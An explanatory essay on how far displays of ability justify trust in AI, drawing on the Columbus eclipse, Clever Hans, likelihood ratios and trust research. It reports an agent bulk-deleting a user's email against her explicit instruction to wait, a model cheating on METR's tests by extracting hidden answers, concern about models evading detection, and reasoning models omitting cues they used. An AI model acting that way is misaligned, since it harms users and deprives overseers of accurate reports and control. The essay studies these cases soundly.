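# Can striking displays of ability justify trust in AI systems?

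## What a display of ability is evidence for

A display, or capability demonstration, is a performance, result or test score that someone shows to an audience as evidence of what a system can do. AI developers use displays to win over customers, investors and the public. People who see or read about a display then have to decide how much to rely on the product, such as whether to let it answer their email or write software that nobody will read line by line. Few of them can find out how the system produced the result, so they have to work out what the result alone gives them reason to believe.

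In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an AI agent that can run commands and send messages for its user as well as answer questions. She had tested it for weeks on a small practice inbox, where it worked well. In the account that Willison (2026) reproduced, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete but to do nothing until she approved. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered "compaction", in which the software condenses earlier conversation to save space, and the instruction was lost. The agent began deleting mail in bulk and continued while she messaged it to stop. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent deleted hundreds of emails, and Yue said that its success on the practice inbox had made her overconfident.

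### Ability, reliability and conduct

Those weeks were good evidence of ability, which is what a system can do at least once under some conditions. OpenClaw could clearly read a mailbox and make useful suggestions about it. Reliability is how often a system succeeds across the conditions in which people will use it, and the evidence for that covered only small inboxes. Conduct, which is separate from both, is whether the system does what its user asked, stays within what the user permitted and reports truthfully. The agent deleted email competently, but it did so after Yue had told it to wait.

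AI systems can become much more capable without becoming much more reliable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. One of their twelve measures detects inconsistency that an average score can hide. They run an agent several times on each task, take the share *p* of runs that succeed, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the results over all the tasks. The result for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

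Two agents can both score 50% on a benchmark but differ in consistency. One solves the same half of the tasks every time and always fails the rest, so its consistency is 1. The other has an even chance on every task, so its consistency is 0. A user can give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but cannot predict when the second will succeed. Given enough attempts, however, the second agent will solve every task at least once, so a developer who showed only those successes could make it look more impressive than the first.

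Besides consistency, Rabanser and colleagues measure whether an agent keeps working when a tool fails or a user rephrases the request, and whether its stated confidence matches its results. They borrow these standards from fields such as aviation, where the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, a rate that no display could establish.

They also count how often an agent violates set constraints, such as a ban on exposing personal data, but leave this count out of the overall reliability score, because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Users seem to make a similar distinction. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students completed five everyday tasks with OpenClaw. When the agent acted without first showing them what it would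 do, the students regretted delegating the task even where they rated the output a success. They trusted the agent least with sending an email to a professor (3.10 on a five-point scale), and this was also the task where they most wanted it to ask first (4.65), although checking a final assignment before submission carried higher stakes. The study was small, covered one kind of user and used questions written for the occasion, so the exact numbers matter less than the overall pattern that good work did not make up for unauthorised actions.

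### What trust rests on

One of the two dominant accounts of what makes people trust someone or something is Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), which is about people at work. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it. In their model, trust depends on three perceived qualities: ability, which is skill within some domain; benevolence, which is wanting to do good to the person who trusts; and integrity, which is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable.

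Mayer and colleagues stress that ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently. Their example is a junior employee considering a possible mentor. The mentor may know the profession, the company and its politics thoroughly, so the employee can tell that the mentor could help, but not whether the mentor will. Even a mentor of great ability and known integrity might use the employee's confession of a mistake to benefit the company at the employee's expense. Predictability isn't enough for trust either, because a boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but nobody wants to bring him any.

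Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) adapted this idea to machines. It describes three bases for trust: performance (what the automation does), process (how it does it, and whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as the designers intended). It matches these to ability, integrity and benevolence, respectively.

A display is evidence of what Mayer and colleagues call ability and Lee and See call performance. It is only partial evidence of performance, because Lee and See's term includes the whole history of a system's operation and a display is usually one episode from it. Neither account treats reliability as a separate factor. Lee and See include it in performance, alongside competence, whereas Mayer and colleagues, discussing an earlier model that listed reliability separately, say that a lack of it would damage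 a person's perceived integrity. Since the two standard accounts classify reliability differently, it is safer to treat it as separate from both performance and integrity.

People still infer a machine's process and purpose from its performance, which Lee and See describe as an ordinary part of how trust forms. Someone watches a machine work, infers something about its mechanism, and from the mechanism infers what its designers intended. Either inference can be right or wrong, and an audience that has seen only the performance has no independent way to check. Lee and See add that trust with a single basis tends to be fragile.

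Scholars disagree about whether the concepts of benevolence and integrity apply to software at all. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) says that both are hard to apply to something that isn't an agent in the human sense. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reviews the philosophical debate, in which some writers deny that anyone can trust an AI system, since it has no feelings and cannot bear responsibility, and others adapt theories of trust to fit. Conduct is easier to work with here. An observer can count how often an agent exceeded its permissions without first deciding whether it means well, and questions about motive can go to the company that built it.

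### Trust, reliance and good evidence

Lee and See call trust an attitude and reliance a behaviour, and people often show one without the other. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who trusted their teaching assistants but avoided asking them questions because they feared looking foolish. The same students thought AI systems made many mistakes but used them heavily. One considered AI terrible at maths but used it when stuck at two in the morning because nothing else was available. Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, but they do show that heavy use doesn't prove trust. Baltes and colleagues make the same criticism of software research, where some studies treat a programmer's acceptance of generated code as a measure of trust. Several of these studies have co-authors at companies that sell the tools.

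Trust here means a willingness to depend on a system without checking each thing it does. Such trust is justified when the evidence indicates that the system is as reliable and well behaved as its use requires. Sending messages in someone's name requires a good deal of reliability and good conduct, far more than sorting holiday photographs does.

A person can trust a system without any such evidence. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, one of Lee and See's examples, did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See call this overtrust, which is trust that exceeds what the system can do. The opposite error, distrust, leads people to reject automation that would have helped them. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's capabilities.

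Philosophers distinguish justified trust from well-grounded trust. As Baltes and colleagues explain, trust is justified if it rests on good evidence and well-grounded if it fits the facts, and either can occur without the other. Someone who reads convincing reports of a system's performance may be justified in trusting it, but that trust is ungrounded if the reports are forged. If someone trusts a good system on a hunch, their trust is well-grounded but unjustified. An audience can work only on the justification, by asking how strong its evidence is.

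### How far a display should move a belief

The likelihood ratio puts a number on that strength. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. To update a belief, one writes it as odds and multiplies:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a system can do a certain kind of work, then sees a display that 80% of able systems would produce but only 4% of unable ones would. Out of 100 such systems, 20 are able, and 16 of those would produce the display. Of the 80 unable systems, about 3.2 would. The chance that the system is able is therefore 16 out of 19.2, or about 83%. The same result follows from the odds, because the display is 20 times as likely to come from an able system, which raises the odds from 1:4 to 5:1.

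The ratio depends mostly on the 4%, which is how often an audience would see the same display if the claim were false. Audiences easily overlook this figure. Any rival cause, meaning an explanation for the display other than the one the audience has in mind, raises that figure and lowers the ratio.

The same display may provide no evidence about conduct. If a well-behaved system and a badly behaved one would perform equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1, and someone who was 70% confident of good conduct before the display should still be 70% confident afterwards. But the stakes are higher, because the 30% chance of bad conduct now applies to a system known to be more capable.

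A successful demonstration is some evidence that a system is reliable, but not much. A system that succeeds 99% of the time is only 1.65 times as likely to get through a single demonstration as one that succeeds 60% of the time. If the two kinds of system seemed equally likely beforehand, one success raises the probability that the system is the more reliable kind to about 62%. Telling them apart requires a track record that counts successes and failures over all uses in a stated period.

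Ability and conduct can be hard to separate even with test results. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, tried to measure the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a set of software tasks. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, the set had over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and METR wanted to find the length of task that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task had ruled out. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

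METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a result of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave over 270 hours, and excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. A model was likely to pass a task whether it had solved the problem or found an existing answer, so anyone who saw only the score couldn't tell which had happened.

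The misconduct here was fairly overt, so it was informative. METR took some comfort in that, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse misconduct. It also said that a future model showing much less of this behaviour could worry it more, because the model might have learned to escape detection. A clean test is good evidence of good conduct only if a badly behaved model would probably get caught. As that probability falls, the ratio approaches 1.

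### Who is looking

What a display of ability is evidence for depends on what else the observer can check. The people who can inspect a system are mostly its developer's staff, who have the model, its training records and the logs of internal use. Even they can only partly explain a large neural network because, as Nick Chater and Simon Myers write for Warwick Business School, its function is spread across billions of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and their interactions, with no module that a person could read. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to map what those weights compute, has produced insights but may prove impractical on its own. A model's explanation of its own answer may not reliably reflect the computation behind it.

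Customers can test a system's outputs by trying it on their own work, under their own conditions, and outside evaluators can test them more systematically. METR had more access than most evaluators. OpenAI gave it the final model, a version without some of the usual safeguards, the model's raw written reasoning and information about internal incidents. METR still said that this kind of testing could not establish whether later models were merely getting better at evading the monitoring. Establishing that would take deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

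Everyone else reads a report of the display, so they have to ask how probable the report is, not how probable the display is. In the earlier example with a 20% starting belief, suppose the reader thinks that a developer with an unable system would publish an equally impressive report one time in five. The comparison is then 80% against 20% instead of 80% against 4%. The ratio drops from 20 to 4, and the reader's belief rises to only 50% instead of 83%.

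A report is stronger evidence when it carries an outside evaluator's name, but how much stronger depends on the terms the evaluator worked under. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post before publication. METR said the review did not change its conclusions or tone. It also said that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

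## Displays whose cause the audience did not know: eclipses and the horse Clever Hans

Long before computers, audiences had to judge displays they could not explain. Two of the best-known cases are a lunar eclipse in Jamaica in 1504 and a horse in Berlin in 1904. The cause of each display is now known, so we can compare what the audience concluded with what the evidence supported.

### Columbus in Jamaica

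In June 1503, on his fourth voyage to the Americas, Christopher Columbus ran his last two ships aground on the north coast of Jamaica because they were too worm-eaten to stay afloat. The main account of what followed is a biography by his son Ferdinand, who was there (Project Gutenberg has an old English translation). The Taíno, who lived on the island, at first sold the crew food in exchange for glass beads, scraps of tin and small bells. After some months they brought less food. They had lost interest in the beads, and Ferdinand admits that each Spaniard ate in a day what would have fed an islander for twenty.

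The Taíno also had reason to think badly of the Spaniards. In January 1504 a large part of the crew mutinied and went about the island taking food by force. When the mutineers tried to reach Hispaniola by canoe and the weather turned, they lightened the boats by killing the islanders who were paddling or driving them into the sea, and eighteen islanders died.

Columbus had an almanac on board that listed future eclipses. ESA's *The Eclipse that saved Columbus* attributes it to the German astronomer Regiomontanus, while other accounts credit Abraham Zacuto. A lunar eclipse was due on the evening of 29 February. Columbus called the island's leaders together and told them, through an interpreter, that God was angry with them for neglecting to bring food and would punish them with pestilence and famine. He said that, as a sign, the moon would rise that night looking angry and blood-red. Ferdinand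 says that some of them left afraid and others thought it an idle threat.

The moon rose already partly dark, and the darkness spread. People came running with provisions and begged Columbus to intercede. He said he would speak to God. He then shut himself away until he knew the eclipse was about to end, and came out to announce that God had forgiven them. From then on, according to Ferdinand, the crew had all the food it needed.

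Nobody recorded the Taíno's own version of these events. The historian McClure (2015) treats the story as part of a legend that Ferdinand's biography established, and The Conversation's *The ghost has taken the spirit of the moon* (2024) is similarly cautious. The eclipse certainly happened, but the report of what the Taíno thought comes from the family of Columbus, who tricked them.

Even so, the reasoning that Ferdinand attributes to the islanders isn't foolish. They had seen eclipses before and took them for bad omens, so a red moon alone would not have raised Columbus's standing. His forecast impressed them because they thought no one on earth could know in advance what would happen in the heavens. They concluded that God must have told him. This argument by elimination fails because they didn't consider the true cause.

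The cause the audience did not know was record-keeping. A lunar eclipse happens when the earth comes between the sun and a full moon. Because the moon's orbit is tilted by a few degrees, the three line up only during two seasons a year, each lasting about 35 days. Eclipses also repeat after 223 lunar months, or about 18 years and 11 days. Anyone with long enough records can find these patterns, and people outside Europe did too. According to The Conversation, astronomers in the Torres Strait Islands planned a ceremony in advance for the night of a total lunar eclipse. The Maya kept tables of eclipse predictions in the Dresden Codex. In a short story by Augusto Monterroso, a Spanish priest tries Columbus's trick on Maya captors who already have such tables. They sacrifice him during the eclipse while one of them recites the dates of future ones.

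### Hobbes, Locke and Hume on wonders

In the chapter *Of Miracles and Their Use* in *Leviathan* (1651), his book on political authority, the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes says that people wonder at an event only if it is rare and they cannot imagine a natural cause for it. Since people differ in what they know, "the same thing may be a miracle to one, and not to another." His first example is eclipses, which common people took for supernatural works while others could have predicted the very hour from their natural causes. He asks what reputation for miraculous power a man might have gained by announcing the hour of a solar eclipse before anyone knew there was a science of the stars.

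Hobbes also notes that people stop wondering at things they see often, even if they never learn the cause. A talking horse would be a miracle, but nobody marvels that animals produce young. Yet most people understand the second no better than the first, and in Hobbes's day nobody did. So a lack of surprise doesn't show that an audience understands what it is watching, since the audience may just be used to it.

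In chapter 32 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes asks how anyone can tell a true prophet from a false one. He requires a prophet both to perform a miracle and to teach the religion already established. He cites a passage in Deuteronomy in which a prophet's sign comes true but the people must still reject him because he tells them to follow other gods. He also mentions the Egyptian sorcerers, who matched several of Moses's wonders without being sent by God. Hobbes adds that a prediction must come true immediately or soon afterwards, because listeners cannot use it as a test if it falls due after their death.

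Columbus's sign meets that last condition, since the moon rose red the same night. But the accompanying message, that God wanted the Taíno to feed the Spaniards, needed separate support and had none. In chapter 36 Hobbes also urges caution because anyone who claims to show people the way to happiness is in effect claiming to rule them, and most people would like to rule. In chapter 37 he adds that a private person may judge reports of miracles by asking who gains if people believe them.

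Hobbes's remedy is less useful. He wants subjects to let the sovereign decide publicly whether a miracle has occurred, though he concedes that they may privately think what they like. The ruling may keep the peace, but it gives viewers no new evidence about what happened unless the sovereign has investigated. His more lasting contribution is the idea that a wonder and the message attached to it need separate checks.

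In *A Discourse of Miracles* (dated 1701–2), John Locke defines a miracle as an event that a spectator perceives but cannot comprehend, that seems to him contrary to the established course of nature, and that he therefore takes to be divine. Locke saw that whether an event counted as a miracle would then depend on the observer, but replied that this was true of any workable definition, because people can judge what exceeds the laws of nature only by what they know of nature. A stricter definition, limited to acts that only God could perform, would, he argued, be useless to ordinary believers and probably to philosophers too, because nobody knows everything that lesser beings can do.

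Locke nevertheless thought that miracles could serve as credentials for a messenger from God. He imagines several people watching Jesus. One is convinced when Jesus calms a storm, but another attributes that to chance or "skill in the weather" and believes only after seeing him walk on the sea. A third suspects that a spirit helped him walk, and believes only after he cures a man of palsy. Each spectator is convinced once he can think of no other cause for what he has seen.

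Locke proposes to tell a true messenger from impostors by whose signs show the greater power. When Moses and the Egyptian sorcerers both produced serpents, a spectator could not have chosen between them until Moses's serpent ate theirs and he produced lice, which they could not do. Locke also counts the number of wonders, since two show more power than one. But he rules out in advance any message that dishonours God or conflicts with morality, so even for him a display of power is not enough.

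This argument assumes that God would never let an impostor outdo his own messenger. No such guarantee applies to human performers. If two of them compete at predicting eclipses, the winner probably has the better almanac, and the result is no evidence of which one is honest.

Most people, though, only hear or read about wonders. Locke says that someone who believes the report puts himself in the spectator's place. Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748), argued that the reader is in a much weaker position, because he also has to consider whether the report is false. Hume held that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false than for the event to have happened. According to Pomona College's teaching notes on Hobbes, the question of whether to trust such reports grew out of a view held by many Protestants, including Hobbes, that miracles no longer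 occurred. They dismissed modern reports of miracles, which invited people to ask why ancient reports should be doubted less.

To put Hume's comparison in numbers, suppose a reader thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a certain wonder took place, and that people in the witness's position falsely report such wonders one time in a thousand. Out of a million such situations, there would be one true report and about a thousand false ones, so a reader who hears the story should put the chance that it is true at only about 0.1%. A fairly reliable witness's story can be almost certainly false if the event was improbable enough to begin with.

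According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Miracles*, scholars still disagree about what exactly Hume was arguing and how much depends on his defining a miracle as a violation of the laws of nature. His own example shows the danger of applying the rule too confidently to events that are merely unfamiliar. An Indian prince who had never been anywhere cold refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume says the prince reasoned justly from his experience, though he was wrong.

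### What the eclipse did prove

An audience can check a forecast, unlike most expert claims. The philosopher Alvin Goldman makes this point in *Experts* (2001), an article about how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. The novice could compare their track records, but this seems to require judging statements that only an expert can judge. Goldman answers that the same statement can be beyond a layperson at one time and easy to assess at another. His example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. A person needs astronomy to assess it today, but anybody in Santa Fe will be able to check it on the day by looking up.

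Goldman's argument applies to the Taíno, who didn't need to understand Columbus's tables to see that his forecast came true. They could reasonably conclude that he had some reliable way of predicting eclipses. Luck was a poor explanation, because a partial or total lunar eclipse is visible from any one place only about once a year. Someone who picked a night at random would succeed about once in 365 tries, or about once in thirteen if they knew that lunar eclipses happen only at full moon.

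The forecast was therefore strong evidence that the tables were good, but weaker evidence about Columbus, since anyone with the same book could have made it. He also used the eclipse to estimate how far west he had sailed, by comparing its local time in Jamaica with its local time in Europe. People everywhere see a lunar eclipse at the same moment, so each hour of difference between local clocks corresponds to 15 degrees of longitude. Columbus put Jamaica 7 hours and 15 minutes from Cádiz, but the true figure is 4 hours and 44 minutes, so he was wrong by nearly 38 degrees. An audience that had just seen him predict the eclipse correctly would have had no reason to expect such a large error.

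The eclipse was not evidence that God favoured Columbus, since it would have come whether God was angry or not. Only his threat of pestilence and famine could have tested that claim, and nobody found out whether it would have come true, because the Taíno gave him what he wanted. The correct forecast was not evidence of goodwill either, since the almanac worked equally well for a selfish reader. To anyone who knew about the almanac, the performance was evidence of bad conduct, because Columbus had invented a message from God and pretended to pray while he waited for the shadow to pass.

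### How ignorance of causes changes the numbers

We can use the likelihood ratio to calculate how much it mattered that the audience did not know about the almanac. Suppose a viewer starts with a 20% belief that God is informing Columbus, as he claims. If God is informing him, there is a 90% chance that the display will go as promised. The calculation also requires the chance that a rival cause would produce the same display.

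A viewer who has heard of astronomical tables, or at least of clever tricks, might put the chance of seeing the display when the claim is false at 30%. Out of 100 comparable cases, the claim is true in 20, and 18 of those produce the display. It is false in 80, and 24 of those produce it too. The viewer should then give the claim a probability of 18 out of 42, or about 43%.

A second viewer can think of no rival cause and assigns a 1% chance to seeing the display if the claim is false. The 80 false cases then yield only 0.8 displays, so the claim is true in 18 out of 18.8 displays, or 96%. Both viewers started from the same belief, saw the same eclipse and did the arithmetic correctly. Their likelihood ratios, 3 for the first and 90 for the second, differed only because of the causes each could imagine.

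The second viewer mistook "I can think of no other cause" for "there is almost certainly no other cause". A better way to estimate the chance that an unknown cause would produce the display is to ask how often things that once seemed inexplicable turned out to have an ordinary explanation. Someone who sets this chance at 20% ends at 53%, without having to name the cause. People who know little about a field should set it higher than specialists do, because they know fewer of the possible causes. In practice they may set it lower, because they quickly run out of causes to consider.

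Repeating a display may not make it stronger evidence. Locke thought that two wonders show more power than one, which is right if each would need a separate cause in the absence of divine help. Suppose Columbus had predicted two eclipses, and the first viewer thought the two successes independent. The ratio of 3 would apply twice, and the viewer's belief in divine help would rise from 20% to 69%. But if the rival cause is an almanac, the same almanac could explain both predictions. The chance of two successes without divine help is still about 30%, while the chance with it has dropped to 81% (90% of 90%), so the viewer's belief ends at about 40%, slightly lower than after one eclipse. Even a hundred successful predictions from the same almanac would be excellent evidence that the almanac is accurate, but no evidence of divine help.

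Ignorance can also cause the opposite error, in which a viewer misses real ability because he can't tell a hard feat from an easy one. Suppose the claim is only that the forecaster has reliable knowledge of the sky, and a viewer again starts at 20%. He has never paid attention to the moon and thinks it turns red every few weeks, so that anyone who predicted it would probably be right. If he puts the chance of success without knowledge at 80%, the correct prediction raises his confidence only to 22%. An astronomer who knows how rarely a guess at the night and hour succeeds might put that chance at 1% and end at 96%. The 1% figure is sensible for this claim, although it was badly wrong for the claim about God.

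Ferdinand records a more stubborn version of this error among the mutineers. Some time after the eclipse, a small ship from Hispaniola reached Columbus, delivered wine and bacon, and left the same night. Columbus sent the mutineers part of the bacon to persuade them that help was coming. Their leaders replied that the ship was a phantom he had conjured by magic, since a real one would have stayed longer and taken him away. Such magic could explain any evidence. If the mutineers thought Columbus could conjure a ship as easily as receive a real one, the likelihood ratio was 1 and no ship could have changed their minds.

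### Clever Hans

Watching for tricksters would not have protected the audience of Clever Hans, because the person exhibiting the horse fully believed in its abilities.

Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, spent about four years teaching a stallion named Hans much as he would have taught a child, with counting frames, number cards and a blackboard. By the summer of 1904 crowds were coming to his courtyard to watch. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, nodding or shaking his head, or walking to the right object. He appeared to add, multiply and handle fractions, read German words, tell the time and recognise musical notes. Von Osten charged no admission and let other people question the horse. Hans could answer some questions even when his owner was away, which made a secret signal from von Osten seem very unlikely.

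In September 1904 a commission of thirteen people examined the horse. They included a circus owner, the director of the Berlin zoo, a vet, schoolteachers, army officers and Carl Stumpf, who directed the psychological institute at the University of Berlin. They reported that they had found no trick and could rule out any kind of unintentional signal then known. They concluded that the case deserved serious scientific study.

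The commission correctly found no trick, and many people took this as support for the claim that Hans could think. The calculation above shows why the finding might have that effect and how far it could mislead. Suppose someone thought that, if Hans could not do arithmetic, there was still a 30% chance of seeing such a display, with 20 points for a deliberate trick and 10 for all other explanations. Ruling out tricks lowers the 30% to 10% and raises belief in the horse's arithmetic from 43% to 69%. Belief should rise somewhat, because a serious alternative has been eliminated. But the true explanation was among the others, and a search for cheating was not designed to find it.

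### Pfungst's experiments

Stumpf continued the investigation with Oskar Pfungst, who did most of the experimental work that autumn and published it as a book in 1907. They put up a tent in the courtyard to keep out distractions and had several people besides von Osten question the horse. Pfungst then changed one condition at a time.

Pfungst first varied what the questioner knew, mixing two kinds of trial. In one, the questioner looked at a card with a number on it, showed it to Hans and asked him to tap that number. In the other, the questioner held up the card without looking at it, so only Hans could see the number. Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number and 8% of the time when the questioner didn't.

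Pfungst found the same pattern with written words. In the addition tests, one person whispered a number into the horse's ear and another whispered a second, so that neither knew the total. Hans had seemed to add with ease, but now he almost always failed. He appeared to need somebody in front of him who knew the answer.

To find out how the answer reached Hans, Pfungst fitted him with large blinkers and had the questioner stand out of his sight. Hans pulled and twisted to get the questioner back in view. He was right in 89% of the trials where he managed to see the questioner and in 6% of those where he did not. Sound evidently made little difference, so the signal had to be visual.

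Pfungst next watched the questioners instead of the horse. After asking a question, a person would lean forward slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans would begin to tap. At the right number, the person's tension eased and his head rose, often by a millimetre or so, and Hans stopped. Von Osten and the other questioners did this without knowing it. When asked to pick out a coloured cloth, Hans went roughly where the questioner was facing.

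Such an observation could have been a coincidence, so Pfungst tried producing the movements on purpose. He could start Hans tapping by leaning forward, without asking anything, and stop him at any number by straightening up. Finally, he took the horse's part himself in the laboratory. He had 25 people stand beside him and think of a number, and he tapped with his hand until he saw the small movement of the head. All but two made the movement, although they did not know what he was looking for.

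His first test was so effective because the two explanations predicted different results. In an ordinary demonstration, a horse that could calculate and a horse that could read faces would both get the answer right. If the questioner did not know the answer, only the horse that could calculate would get it right. The most impressed viewer from the earlier calculation is 96% sure that Hans can do arithmetic. When the questioner does not know the answer, Hans should be wrong only about 2% of the time if he can do arithmetic, but about 92% of the time if he depends on cues. One wrong answer therefore lowers the viewer's belief from 96% to about 33%, and a second lowers it to about 1%, so two questions could undo the effect of a summer of successful demonstrations.

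Hans did have a surprising ability. Years of rewards for stopping at the right moment had taught him to notice movements that thirteen experienced observers had missed. But this was not the ability people had come to see. People consult a calculator mainly to find out something they don't know, and Hans failed when his questioner didn't know the answer. His success rate in the courtyard would have been a good guide to further performances there, but a very bad guide to how he would do under other conditions.

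Von Osten never accepted the result and went on showing the horse. His sincerity had made the display more persuasive because it ruled out fraud, but he was as mistaken as his audience. Nobody had known how Hans produced his answers, so honest testimony could not have revealed it. In a deliberately staged display, such as a company's edited video of its own product, at least one person knows how the effect was produced.

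### The same problem in machine learning

Researchers now use "Clever Hans" for a computer system that gets the right answers by relying on an incidental feature of its test. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example, which happens to involve pictures of horses.

They studied an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures by what they show, trained on a widely used public collection of labelled photographs. It recognised horses well on the standard test. The researchers then worked backwards through the classifier's calculations to show how much each part of a picture contributed to the result. For many of the horse pictures, the part that contributed most was a line of text in the corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection carried a tag naming their source,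 and the classifier had learned to associate the tag with horses.

They confirmed this with the same sort of change that Pfungst had made. The classifier no longer recognised a horse when they removed the tag from the picture, and it labelled a sports car a horse when they pasted the tag onto the car's picture. The test score had not revealed the problem because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs and carried the same tags. Testing on more of these photographs would not have revealed it either, just as asking Hans more questions with von Osten standing there would not have revealed how the horse got his answers.

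This was an older kind of classifier, based on statistics of small image patches. For comparison, the team also examined a neural network that had first learned from a much larger set of pictures, and it relied mainly on the horse and its rider. So not every high score results from a shortcut. But both programs did well on the test, and a buyer could not have known from the score alone which of them had learned what a horse looks like.

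The problem persists in larger and newer systems. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined programs that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The images of infected and uninfected patients often came from different hospitals, and the programs learned to tell the sources apart, partly by text markers near the edges of the images and by how the patients were positioned. They performed almost perfectly on new images from the same sources but much worse on images from elsewhere. In 2025 Jacob Kauffmann and colleagues found similar shortcuts in models that learn from unlabelled data. Developers build many products on such models, so one hidden shortcut can end up in all of them.

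A language model can be asked how it reached an answer, but its explanation may leave out the cause. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer in the prompt, much as Pfungst had varied what the questioner knew. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and later ones may mention such hints more often, but the researchers could only measure the omission because they controlled the hint. A user who saw one answer and its reasoning would usually have read a plausible account that left out the actual cue.

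## Experiments on how people judge AI after seeing it perform

Researchers who study AI can ask people how confident they are before and after a performance, which nobody did with the crowds in Jamaica or Berlin. The researchers show people a success or a failure, record how their expectations change, and compare those expectations with how well the system actually performs.

In *Human Learning about AI* (2025), the Harvard economists Dreyfuss and Raux report a set of experiments on how people judge AI after seeing it perform. They propose that people rely on human projection, the assumption that tasks that are hard or easy for people are also hard or easy for AI. Someone who watches a chatbot solve a difficult equation then expects it to manage simple sums, because a person who could solve the equation could also do the sums.

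### Reading ability from hard and easy questions

School examiners usually assume that a student's chance of answering a question correctly rises with the student's ability and falls with the question's difficulty. Suppose a strong student gets 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak student gets 85% and 15%. The strong student is then four times as likely as the weak one to get a hard question right, but only 1.1 times as likely to get an easy one right. Wrong answers distinguish the two students better when the question is easy, because the weak student is three times as likely to fail an easy question but only about twice as likely to fail a hard one.

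This is good reasoning about students. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that people apply the same scale of difficulty to AI, and they express the idea as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

The weight λ runs from 0, for someone who knows which tasks are hard for the AI, to 1, for someone who judges only by which tasks are hard for people. Dreyfuss and Raux derive the formula by assuming that a person first guesses that tasks are as hard for the AI as they are for people, then corrects that guess with whatever they know about the AI. The vaguer that knowledge is, the closer λ is to 1. Projection may therefore be reasonable when people know little about the AI, and Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call it a bias. It still misleads people when the AI's failures don't follow human difficulty.

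### A chatbot takes a school mathematics test

To find such a case, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. The problems ranged from fourth grade to the end of high school. About 41 adults recruited online answered each problem, and the share who got it wrong was the measure of its difficulty. The economists then gave the same problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5.

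ChatGPT got 82% right, against 67% for the adults, and its mistakes were unrelated to how hard people found the problems. It missed roughly a fifth of both the problems that almost everyone solved and those that almost nobody solved. No human test-taker showed this pattern, and neither did other chatbots of the time. GPT-4 solved nearly all the easy problems and did only slightly worse on the harder ones. Google's Bard did clearly worse as human difficulty rose, so people who projected human difficulty onto it would have predicted its performance fairly well.

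In the main experiment, 911 people predicted how ChatGPT would do, and a separate group of 222 predicted how a randomly chosen person would do. Neither group heard about the other. For each problem, participants first gave their own answer and then the percentage chance that ChatGPT, or the other person, got it right. They earned a little money for accurate predictions.

Participants expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and about 65% of the hardest. Its real success rate was close to 80% at every level of difficulty, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. Another group predicted how people would do, and their expectations fell twice as steeply with difficulty. However, the most optimistic tenth of that group had almost the same slope as those predicting ChatGPT. It looks as though participants imagined ChatGPT as a person who is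 very good at maths, rather than only partly applying their expectations of people to it.

The next step tested how seeing a single performance changes people's expectations. Each of 809 participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT would solve a particular hard problem, saw its real answer to a different problem, and then estimated again. The problem they saw was among either the easiest or the hardest, and ChatGPT had either solved it or failed. The economists estimated that success on a hard problem raised expectations by about 13 percentage points more than success on an easy one, while failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one.

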